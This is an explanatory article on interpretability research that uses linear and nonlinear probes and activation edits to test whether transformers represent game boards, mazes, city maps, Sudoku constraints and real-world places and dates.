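# Probing transformers for beliefs about the environment and the self

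## What does it mean to find a belief inside a network?

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network holds while it works. Researchers record the numbers the network computes between input and output, then train a second, much smaller program to recover some fact from them, such as whether a sentence is true or which piece stands on a square of a game board. Often they then change the numbers to see whether the network's behaviour changes to match. Probing is part of interpretability research, the effort to explain in human terms what networks do. Its main subject today is the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude.

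Probing bears on a long-running dispute about whether language models store many correlations between words or keep track of the situation a text describes. Their basic training rewards only good guesses about the next piece of text, and a network could become good at this in either way. Outputs often fit both accounts, so researchers look inside the network.

### From text to activations

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For example, a common tokenizer cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns them into the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The network has a vector (a list of numbers) for each identifier, and everything it does afterwards is arithmetic on vectors.

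The network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. After "New Orleans is in", an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. During training, an algorithm compares the network's predictions with the token that came next and adjusts its internal settings, called weights, so that the right token would have received a slightly higher probability. To write a longer text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the prompt and runs the network again.

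Between input and output lies a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. Attention moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. Then a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the existing vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

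h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attentionₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ is the vector after layer l. This running total is called the residual stream, and each layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it. The next-token prediction depends only on the final vector at the last position, so any information from the earlier text that affects the prediction has to reach that vector.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input, while its weights stay fixed once training ends. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, relates this to a distinction in the philosophy of mind between a belief that someone holds even while asleep and a judgment active at this moment. A network would store such beliefs in its weights and make such judgments in its activations. For example, the weights can store the fact that Paris is the capital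 of France even when no prompt calls for it. If a prompt tells a new story in which a key is in a chest, only the activations can represent the key's location, because the network was not trained on that story.

### Reading a fact with a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers: one can place them at many points in a network, and they leave the network as it was. For a yes-or-no fact, a linear probe computes

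p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is the vector of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The product w·h means that one multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns the score s into a probability between 0 and 1, and a score of zero into exactly 0.5. For a fact with several possible values, such as whether a square is empty, black or white, the probe computes one score for each value.

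To train a probe, researchers run the network on many inputs for which they know the answer, save the activations at a chosen layer and position, and fit w and b so that the probe's answers match the known ones as often as possible. The network's own weights do not change. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall.

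Researchers then test the probe on examples they did not use to fit it. In *Emergent World Representations*, for instance, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) fitted their probes on 80% of their examples and reported error rates on the other 20%. Without held-out data, the result would mean little, because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise the answers to a small training set.

Some facts escape a linear probe even when they are plainly there. Suppose that a network holds two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the fact of interest is whether they are equal. The true cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the false ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and no straight line separates the two groups. A nonlinear probe puts a small hidden layer in between:

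p = sigmoid(v·ReLU(Uh + c) + d)

U, c, v and d are the fitted numbers, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Two hidden units are enough here, since ReLU(h₁ + h₂) + ReLU(−h₁ − h₂) is 2 when the two numbers are equal and 0 when they differ. Researchers train and test this probe in the same way as a linear one, though the search for good fitted numbers can get stuck. The result is also harder to interpret. In this example, the network held the two numbers, but the probe compared them. Barez and colleagues advise using the simplest probe that works, because a powerful one may itself compute the fact from other information in the activations.

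A linear probe measures whether information is in a form that a simple formula can pick up. No layer of a network can add information about the input that the input did not contain, but a layer can make existing information easier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion printed out as raw computer code. The printout contains all the information in the photograph, but nobody could recognize the lion from it in time to escape. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, their probes' error in naming the object in a picture fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they probed, although the deeper layers cannot have held more information about the picture. A fact that a probe can recover is decodable, whether or not the network uses it.

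### Changing the fact

Suppose that a probe for "the key is in the chest" reads two activations from a network processing a story, and that it has learned the weights w = (2, −1) and the bias b = 0. If the activations at some point in the story are h = (1.5, 0.5), the score is 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5. Since sigmoid(2.5) is about 0.92, the probe assigns a probability of about 92% to the key being in the chest.

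Now suppose that a researcher wants the activations to stand for the opposite, with a score of −2.5. Many edits would do it. The smallest moves h straight along the direction of w, because any sideways movement adds distance without changing the score. The score must fall by 5, and w·w = 4 + 1 = 5, so the edit subtracts w exactly once:

h′ = (1.5, 0.5) − (2, −1) = (−0.5, 1.5)

The new score is 2 × (−0.5) − 1.5 = −2.5, and p drops to about 0.08. h′ is the mirror image of h across the line where p = 0.5. The edit doesn't change what the network stores at right angles to w, so the sum h₁ + 2h₂ stays at 2.5. Lowering only the first activation, to −1, would have produced the same score, but the move would have been longer (2.5 instead of about 2.24) and the sum would have fallen to 0.

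So far the edit has changed only the probe's answer, as the arithmetic guarantees. The experiment is to replace h with h′ and run the remaining layers. Suppose two networks both produce h = (1.5, 0.5). To determine where a character will look for the key, the later layers compute 2h₁ − h₂ in the first network and h₁ + 2h₂ in the second. The probe gives 0.92 for both networks, and both send the character to the chest, since each formula gives 2.5 (3 − 0.5 in the first, 1.5 + 1 in the second). After the edit, the first network sends the character elsewhere, while the second still sends the character to the chest because the value of h₁ + 2h₂ hasn't changed.

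An intervention is a deliberate change to activations, made to test a prediction about behaviour. If the output then fits the changed fact, the state can be edited as well as decoded. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and not every fact lies along a straight direction in them. A nonlinear probe has no single line to reflect the activations across, so Li and colleagues adjusted them step by step until the probe's output matched the board they wanted.

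Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) used a closely related mirror-image edit to study grammar in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb has to agree with "skater", and a system that treated the verb as part of the clause "the officers love" would wrongly choose "are". They studied versions of BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. They trained linear classifiers to tell whether a word lies inside such a clause, and found eight directions that carried this information. Then they reflected the activations of the missing verb along those directions, enlarged the reflected part fourfold, and let the rest of the network run. If BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar requires, editing the activations to represent the verb as inside the clause should make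 BERT more likely to choose "are".

Editing the representation of the clause boundary changed the network's output, but only when the edit was made in the middle layers. Probing alone would not have shown this difference between layers, because the classifiers could recover the clause boundary from all of them. However, a failed edit does not prove that the network makes no use of the information. As Barez and colleagues point out, the network may hold a second copy elsewhere or reach the same output by another route.

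### When a state deserves the name "belief"

In work on neural networks, "belief" is usually defined functionally, as a state that carries information about something, changes when new evidence arrives and guides what the system does. Each part of this definition requires a different kind of evidence.

Carrying information is the weakest requirement for a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, recall the standard philosophical examples of smoke, which carries information about fire, and a thermometer, which carries information about temperature. Probes test for this kind of reliable connection. But nobody thinks that smoke has beliefs, partly because nothing in the smoke uses that information. A belief can also be false and mislead whoever holds it. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, whose criteria Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, therefore also requires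 that the system use the state for its task and that the state could in principle misrepresent. The edit in the story of the key tests both requirements, because it introduces a falsehood and we can then see whether the network makes the mistakes that someone with that false belief would make.

The same story can illustrate updating. If the next sentence has someone move the key to a drawer, the activations should cross to the other side of the probe's line without a researcher intervening. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how strictly language models in general should have to meet this requirement. It is hard to avoid for a game or a story, because the facts change as the text goes on.

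They take on a harder question, whether a model has a general internal marker for truth, and propose four requirements for one. It should be accurate on questions the model ought to be able to answer. It should be coherent, never marking both a sentence and its negation as true. It should work uniformly across subjects, and the model should use it. Accuracy alone is a poor guide. In earlier work, they examined probes that were more than 80% accurate on common facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated sentences ("Paris is not the capital of France"), accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, which showed that the probes had not been tracking truth.

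Herrmann and Levinstein reject the common objection that a language model cannot believe anything because it only predicts the next token. They argue that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, but humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. This argument seems right, but it shows only that beliefs in the functional sense are possible, and whether a given network has them is an empirical question.

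Researchers can also look for beliefs without examining the network's internals. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of models 16 differently worded questions about the same uncertain fact, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its answers and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked the cases well for the most capable models, with scores of roughly 0.8 to 0.95 where 0.5 would be chance, but much worse for weaker models. Herrmann and Levinstein had doubted in 2024 that behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs in these systems. This evidence suggests they were too pessimistic, at least about simple yes-or-no facts. However, a number inferred from answers has no location in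 the network, so researchers cannot edit it and observe the effect.

None of this implies consciousness. Chalmers notes that even a thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature and has a target for it, and he suggests defining belief-like states so that having them does not require a mind. Some philosophers use "belief" more strictly. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Eric Schwitzgebel holds that a system must have conscious experience to be a clear-cut believer, and would count a system that only behaves and computes in the right way as a borderline case at most. Anyone who shares that view can take "belief" here to mean "belief-like state", because the experiments test only the functional claim.

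### The environment and the system itself

Most experiments that probe for beliefs concern the environment, meaning the game, task or world that the network's input describes. A typical probe predicts whether a particular square of an Othello board holds a black disc. A program can apply the rules to compute the right answer after every move, so examples are easy to label. If a network represents such facts and how they change, and uses these representations, it has a world model.

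Other facts concern the system itself, such as its sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. The right answer is again easy to look up, since whoever runs the model chose the setting. A correct estimate is harder to interpret, because a high temperature makes text erratic, and any careful reader, including a different model, could notice that. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which models estimated their own temperatures no better than those of other models, which suggests that they were reasoning about such systems in general. Similarly, a probe that recovered the temperature from a model's activations might only be detecting the erratic text. A state counts as part of a self-model only if it adds something to what the network already represents about its environment.

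## What did the Othello experiments show?

The most closely studied world model is in a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and black moves first. Each new disc must go on an empty square and enclose at least one opposing disc between itself and another disc of the player's colour, along a row, column or diagonal. The enclosed discs then flip to the player's colour. A player without a legal move passes, and when neither player can move, whoever has more discs wins.

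Suppose black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and white with discs on D5 and E4. Black can open with C5, which encloses D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. White can reply with C6, which encloses D5 on the diagonal between C6 and E4 and turns it white again. The record of this game, "C5, C6", doesn't mention D5, even though the disc there flipped twice and C6 was legal only because of the first flip.

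### Training on moves alone

Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue records of Othello games. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The training data contained no board, no colours and nothing to indicate that C5 and C6 are neighbours. For the main version, a program generated 20 million games by picking legal moves at random. There was no strategy to imitate, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability and illegal moves zero probability.

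On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised its training games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate was 0.02%. A version trained on about 110,000 championship games had an error rate of 5.17%.

These figures count only the network's first choice. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) adds up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves. This total stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58, so the network follows the rules well but not perfectly.

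### Reading and changing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to recover whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% at every layer, while nonlinear probes got down to 1.7% at the seventh layer. On a network with random weights, nonlinear probes at the same layer had an error rate of 26.2%. Even random weights pass on some information about which moves occurred, but a nonlinear probe evidently could not work out the board from that alone, so training had put the information into a more usable form.

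To find out whether the network uses this information, they edited it. Suppose that E6 holds a white disc and the goal is to make it black:

1. Run the network on the game up to the fourth layer and take the vector x at the position of the last move.
2. Apply the probe to x and compute the loss L, a number that is large when the probe's answer differs from the board with a black disc on E6.
3. Change x slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where α sets the size of the step. Repeat this until the probe reports a black disc.
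4. Run the next layer, edit its output in the same way, and continue to the last layer.

Step 3 uses the same method as ordinary training, except that the probe's weights stay fixed and the activations change. Step 4 is necessary because the later layers also read from earlier positions in the game, which the edit doesn't change. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc, and the change lasted only after further edits. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the residual stream to scratch paper on which several layers write the board while others are already using it. So a researcher can read the board at one layer but may need to edit several layers to control it.

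If the edited board has N legal moves, the network's N most probable moves should be exactly those. Li and colleagues counted the legal moves missing from this list and the illegal moves on it. Over 1,000 test cases, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the edited board before the edit and 0.12 after it.

They also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have seen these boards in training, so this is good evidence that the later layers compute legal moves from the represented board. But it doesn't show that they apply the rules in a general form. Whether a move is legal depends only on the lines through its square, and an impossible board can consist largely of lines that are common in ordinary games.

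### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes' failure suggested that the network stores the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* offers a simpler explanation. On odd-numbered moves, one neuron responded to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2, and on even-numbered moves it responded to the same squares with the colours reversed. This suggested that the network tracks whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the other player ("yours"), rather than whether it is black or white.

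With such a code, a linear probe cannot tell black discs from white ones. Let m be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when m and t are equal, and no linear probe can tell whether two such numbers are equal. A linear probe can still identify empty squares, which make up about 53% of squares in Li and colleagues' data. If it identified all of these and guessed the colour of the others, it would be right about 76% of the time, which is close to what linear probes for black and white achieve. Nanda guesses that the nonlinear probe computed the colour itself from whose turn it was and who owned the disc.

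Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the idea systematically on the same network. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, better than the nonlinear probes for black and white. Edits became simpler too. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction w to the residual stream at every layer:

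x′ = x + αw

This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no edit.

In Othello-GPT's representation of the board, "mine" means "belonging to the player to move", which is a fact about the game that anyone following the record could work out. The network predicts both players' moves, so a black disc that isn't flipped is "mine" before black's move, "yours" before white's and "mine" again a move later. Neither player corresponds to the network, so the label is no evidence of a self-model. The encoding is convenient because the rules treat both colours alike, so if every disc on a board changes colour, black's legal moves become white's.

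Linear probes use 192 separate directions, one for each combination of the 64 squares and the three values a square can have. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) showed that these directions share components. Its probe learns a vector r for each square and a vector f for each value, turns the activations into a matrix B, and computes the score for a square having a value as rᵀBf. The probe reached 99% accuracy with little more than half as many parameters as the linear probes. The vectors for the three values needed only two dimensions, one that separates empty from occupied squares and one that separates the two players. Edits to several squares at once also worked with almost no errors.

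In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for a second copy of the board. They removed the directions their probes used after layer 5 and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than picking one of the three values at random. That layer, at least, seems to contain no second copy that a linear probe could read.

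### How the network computes the board

Finding the empty squares is easy, because a square outside the centre is empty until its token appears in the record. The first attention layer collects the earlier moves, and Nanda and colleagues could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy immediately after that layer.

Working out which player owns each disc is harder. A person would update a board after every move, but an eight-layer transformer cannot carry out up to 60 updates one after another. At each layer, the computation for move 20 can use only what lower layers have computed for move 19. If the board for move 19 is finished at one layer, the board for move 20 can be built from it only at a later layer.

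The network seems to get around this partly by copying. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) found that many attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, read only from the moves of the player whose turn it is, and many others only from the opponent's. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) proposes that these heads copy each square's owner from earlier positions, swapping "mine" and "yours" where it was the other player's turn. The heads give more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc on that square. In one example, the network had the wrong owner for D3 at move 18, but the disc had flipped at move 16, and copying from that position corrected the error at move 19. When Maar rebuilt the attention output from this scheme alone, it gave the same owner as the real output for 82% of occupied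 squares.

The MLPs must then compute which discs the latest move flipped. They could use one general procedure for every square and direction, or many rules that each cover a small part of the board. A 2024 analysis argued that they use many such rules, which it called a "bag of heuristics". In one of its examples, a neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied. This is often right, because a disc on A4 is likely to have enclosed the discs next to it towards the centre. It can be wrong if A4 was legal because of a different line, and other rules would then have to correct the mistake.

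Singh and colleagues searched for such neurons automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict its activation. Trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced neurons of this kind with their trees, but it did much worse when they removed the neurons.

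The researchers then tested individual rules. A move to a given square can be legal because of a diagonal or because of a row, for example. They switched off the neurons that, according to their decision trees, responded to one such pattern, and measured the probability of the move. Excluding squares near the centre, the probability fell by an average of 0.062 when that pattern made the move legal and 0.031 when a different pattern did. The neurons therefore matter more for their own pattern. But the move lost nearly all its probability in only 7.7% of cases, so other parts of the network also contribute.

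Maar's results also count against the simplest version of the bag of heuristics, in which single neurons decide which discs flip. Maar listed neurons that seemed to follow simple flipping rules, kept only those relevant to a given move and replaced the other neurons' activations with their averages. The network did no better than when Maar replaced every neuron's activation, except in later layers, where many neurons were kept. Maar calls this mild evidence and does not rule out a bug in the code.

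Nobody has found a single general procedure for flipping discs. Maar's copying scheme comes closest, but different heads still handle different regions of the board. The evidence favours many local rules, some in single neurons and others spread over many. This is compatible with a world model, because local rules can still write to one shared representation of the board that later layers use. But they give less reason to expect correct results in unusual positions than a general procedure would.

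### Where reading works and editing fails

Hazineh and colleagues tested when the network uses the board it represents. They trained versions with one to eight layers. Even the smallest, with one layer and one attention head, chose a legal move about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read most of the board from its activations. They then edited one layer at a time, changing its activations so that the probe would read a different board, and checked whether the network's predictions became more like those for that board.

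In the eight-layer network, these edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, even though the probes there were about 99.5% accurate, because by that point the network has mostly finished using the board to choose moves. In the one-layer network, probes could read the board but edits failed. The only step after that layer turns the vector into move probabilities, and it is too simple to work out which discs a move would enclose. A network with four layers and one attention head gave results similar to those of the full-sized one.

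Late in the game, the network may not need the whole board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which their probes read every square correctly with the first layer at which the network's top moves were all legal. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes legal at an earlier layer than the board was readable, and increasingly so as the game went on. With few squares left, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so cruder rules often work. Yet when Nanda and colleagues edited positions after move 30, errors still fell from 1.99 to 0.11. Hazineh and colleagues' late edits had little effect, but they changed only one layer, whereas Nanda and colleagues changed all of them. The most plausible reading is that the network has shortcuts for late positions but still uses the board as well.

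Training may explain some of the gaps. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) cites evidence that the world model is especially fragile when different boards have the same legal next moves. It attributes this to the training signal, which directly favours features that help predict the next move. Telling two such boards apart doesn't help with that prediction, though it may help later in the game.

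### Other networks and other rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, T5, Llama 2 and Mistral. When trained on the full set of random games, each model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When trained on only 20,000 games, the models had error rates between 24% and 42%. Even the models trained on the full set made errors in 3% to 6% of cases when they had to produce two moves in a row. Models pretrained on ordinary text often did worse than those trained from scratch.

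Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. After mapping, the similarity between models ranged from about 69% to 97%, which they regard as much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. That seems too generous. The models they compared were trained on only 20,000 games and still had error rates as high as 18% for championship games and 38% for random ones. Two networks reading the same game record could also have similar activations because both represent the latest move or the stage of the game. The study shows convincingly that many architectures can learn to make legal moves, but editing activations and probing single squares remain better evidence that models represent the board.

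In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on a mixture of ordinary Othello and one variant, without labelling which game each record came from. In one variant, the rules stayed the same but every square had a different token. The network learned one structure and used it with both sets of tokens. Its board codes for the two games had a similarity of only about 0.03, but rotating one set of directions raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. Rotating the activations for an ordinary game also made the network predict the corresponding moves of the renamed game almost perfectly, at every layer but the last.

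In a second variant, NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line flip, so the same sequence of moves can lead to different boards in the two games. The network again represented both games' boards in largely the same way. Probes trained on one game could be used to edit the network's representation of the other game's board almost as well as probes trained on that other game. The representations differed mainly for squares whose state was likely to differ between the two games.

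A small group of components in layers 4 and 5 determined which rules the network applied. Chawla and colleagues edited these components on game records that were still legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, and measured the probability the network gave to moves that only one of the games allowed. Before the edit, 48% of that probability was on moves legal only in ordinary Othello. Editing the components towards ordinary Othello raised this share to 68%, and editing them towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%.

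The third variant, DelFlank, has very different rules. Enclosed discs disappear, and a player may move next to any disc of their own colour. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in ordinary Othello after ten moves. When a longer record was legal in both games, the probes at layer 5 read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. Editing at layer 2 shifted the predictions towards DelFlank and raised the accuracy for its board to 77%. Editing at layer 5, which had worked for NoMidFlip, had almost no effect, because earlier layers had already classified the game as ordinary Othello.

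## Do models trained on other tasks track the state of the world?

Othello is an unusually convenient test because each square has only three possible values and a model trained on random games has only the rules to learn. Researchers have since studied transformers trained on human chess games, mazes, taxi routes and Sudoku puzzles, and have looked for internal maps and timelines in models trained on ordinary text.

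### Chess boards and players' skill

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The networks received each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time. By the tenth turn, every game in a sample of 100 had a move sequence that did not appear in the training data, so the network wasn't replaying games from memory.

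Karvonen's linear probes had to tell whether a square was empty or held one of the twelve kinds of piece, six for each player. They were 99.6% accurate, compared with 74.7% on a network with random weights. (At least half the squares on a chess board are always empty, which helps to explain the high baseline.)

Karvonen picked a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square, leaving the game record unchanged. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the network's moves would have been legal on a board without the piece, mostly because it moved the missing piece. The edit raised this to 92.0%. Only 85.4% of the edited network's moves were legal on the real board, so some were legal only if the piece was gone, such as moving another piece onto its square. The edit therefore did more than stop the network from moving the piece, which could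 have been enough to score well on this test.

The record of a human game determines the position of every piece, but it gives only indirect evidence of the players' skill. Skill doesn't affect which moves are legal, but it helps predict which move comes next, because strong and weak players choose differently in the same position.

Karvonen trained probes to tell whether a player's Elo rating, a measure of strength based on past results, was below 1550 or above 2050. They were 90.5% accurate, compared with 69.3% for probes on a random network. Karvonen then derived a "skill vector", for example by subtracting the average activations in weak players' games from those in strong players' games. He tested it by having the network play the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting. Adding the vector raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it lowered the rate to 11.9%.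 In games that began with 20 random moves, adding the vector raised the win rate much more, from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen argues that random moves resemble weak play, which the network then continues.

So the network's estimate of how well the players in the record play also affects how well the network itself plays. The estimate isn't a self-model, because it comes from the record and the network would form the same one if other players had made all the moves.

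A random network is a weak baseline for facts about players, because players' habits affect the board position. A probe could infer those habits from the network's representation of the board, even if the network had no separate representation of the player. For *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a network on 5 million Othello games by simulated players who each preferred one of the four corners. They chose the legal move closest to their corner 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. Probes identified the preferred corner with up to 99% accuracy, but the same kind of probe reached 93% on a network trained only on random games, which contain no such preferences for it to learn.

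Baldwin's edits could make a move near a different corner the most likely one, but the original top move stayed more likely than the other legal moves, and the edits never switched the preference to the opposite corner. They also disturbed the network's representation of the board. Editing whose turn it was worked much better, and the later layers then recomputed most of the board from the other player's point of view. The case for a separate representation of player type is therefore weak. Karvonen's case for a representation of skill is stronger because the edit could make play better or worse, although nobody has tested it against Baldwin's stricter baseline.

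### Mazes and streets

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) gave transformers mazes written as text. Each example listed the open connections between neighbouring cells in random order, followed by a start, a target and the shortest path. In their best network, linear probes could read nearly the whole maze from the single token just before the path. Average accuracy was over 90% at the second layer, although this includes some outer walls that are present in every maze.

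A second network, trained only on mazes without forks, formed no clear map. Solving such mazes mostly means following the corridor, so a map is less necessary. However, this network also had about an eighth as many weights as the first, so the training data may not fully explain the difference.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues did not edit the map, and later attempts to do so with linear probes had little success. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) succeeded in editing it with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn, without labels, to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features chosen from a large set. In one maze network, each connection had a single feature of its own. In another, each connection had its own feature plus a generic one that all connections shared. Spies and colleagues think the linear edits failed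 because moving along one probe direction would also have changed the shared feature.

Switching on the feature for a connection that didn't exist often made the networks plan a path as if it did. This worked in 35% of cases in the network with the shared feature. Switching off the feature for an existing connection was less effective. It never worked in the network with the shared feature, because the test mazes had longer descriptions than those in training and the network could not solve them even before the edit.

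A network that learns a city from taxi routes has to store the map in its weights, because a route doesn't include the map the way a maze prompt does. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, each with a start, a destination and a series of turns. Their best network made legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map they reconstructed from its outputs was so tangled that they judged it very far from the real one.

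Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same network's activations and found a much better map. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from when the taxi was there. By matching new activations to the closest average, they identified the taxi's location with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections.

They then "teleported" the taxi when it was one move from its destination by subtracting the vector for its true intersection and adding the vector for another one, from which a different move leads to the destination. The network chose that move in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% with vectors for random intersections. The illegal turns that had made the map look tangled came mainly from the network losing track of its position on unusual routes.

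This network had learned from random walks. Another network of the same size, trained on routes close to the shortest, reached 90% accuracy at only 17.1% of intersections, though it represented the direction of the destination. On such routes, that direction probably predicts most turns, so learning every intersection would improve predictions less.

### Cells or rows in Sudoku

In Sudoku, the player fills a nine-by-nine grid so that each digit from 1 to 9 appears exactly once in every row, column and three-by-three box. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. Each token placed one digit in one cell. The transformer solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

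Probes for the digit in a single cell, trained on the activations just after the clues, were at most about 80% accurate. Probes for whether a row, column or box already contained a digit were perfect in the middle layers. So were probes for whether a digit could still go in a given cell, but this follows from the rows, columns and boxes. Let r, c and b be 1 if the digit is already in the cell's row, column and box respectively, and 0 if it isn't. The digit is allowed only if all three are 0, so a linear probe can use the score

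s = 0.5 − (r + c + b)

which is positive when the digit is allowed and negative when it isn't. The same three numbers do not determine what a cell contains. Suppose there is a 5 in row 1, column 7, another in row 8, column 1, and a third in row 2, column 2. Then r, c and b are all 1 for the top-left cell, although it doesn't contain a 5.

If the network builds its information about cells in this way, probes for cells in the same row should have similar directions, and they did. For a given digit, the similarity between probes was about 0.33 for cells that shared one row, column or box, about 0.65 for cells that shared two of these, and close to zero for unrelated cells.

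Kniazev and Fijalkow compared the cell probes with random guessing. An untrained network would be a stricter baseline for all the probes, because whether a row contains a digit is a sum over the clues, and even random weights might preserve some of that information. Their intervention is therefore important. When the network was about to place a digit, they edited the activations to indicate that the cell's row, column and box already contained it. At layer 4, this changed the network's first choice in over 99% of cases. The new choice was a valid move on the real board in 73% of cases, so the edit often left the rest of the board usable.

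They also found 91 neurons in the last layer that each respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. On boards with two such cells, disabling the neurons for the cell the network was about to fill lowered the probability of the correct placement by 0.59 on average but hardly changed the score for the other cell.

In each of these tasks, the network encodes the state in a form that suits what it has to compute. Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" fit the rules for legal moves, as rows, columns and boxes do in Sudoku. Beckmann and colleagues found something similar in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal next moves tend to have similar vectors. If the network confuses two such intersections, its next move is still legal.

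### Places and dates in language models

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) reports that Meta's Llama-2 models represent the locations of real places. The researchers gave the models the names of about 40,000 places and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations at the last token of each name. They measured success by R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world but only 0.36 for places within New York City. It was 0.84 for the year in which historical figures died.

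Unlike the state of a game, these facts don't change, so the model has to recall where Paris is but never has to update it. Gurnee and Tegmark also recognised that the map might have come from their probes rather than the model. If a model represents only which country a place is in, a probe can learn the coordinates of each country's centre and still do well. They tested this by leaving out whole countries when training the probes. The probes then tended to place the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong location, which Gurnee and Tegmark considered weak evidence for a real map.

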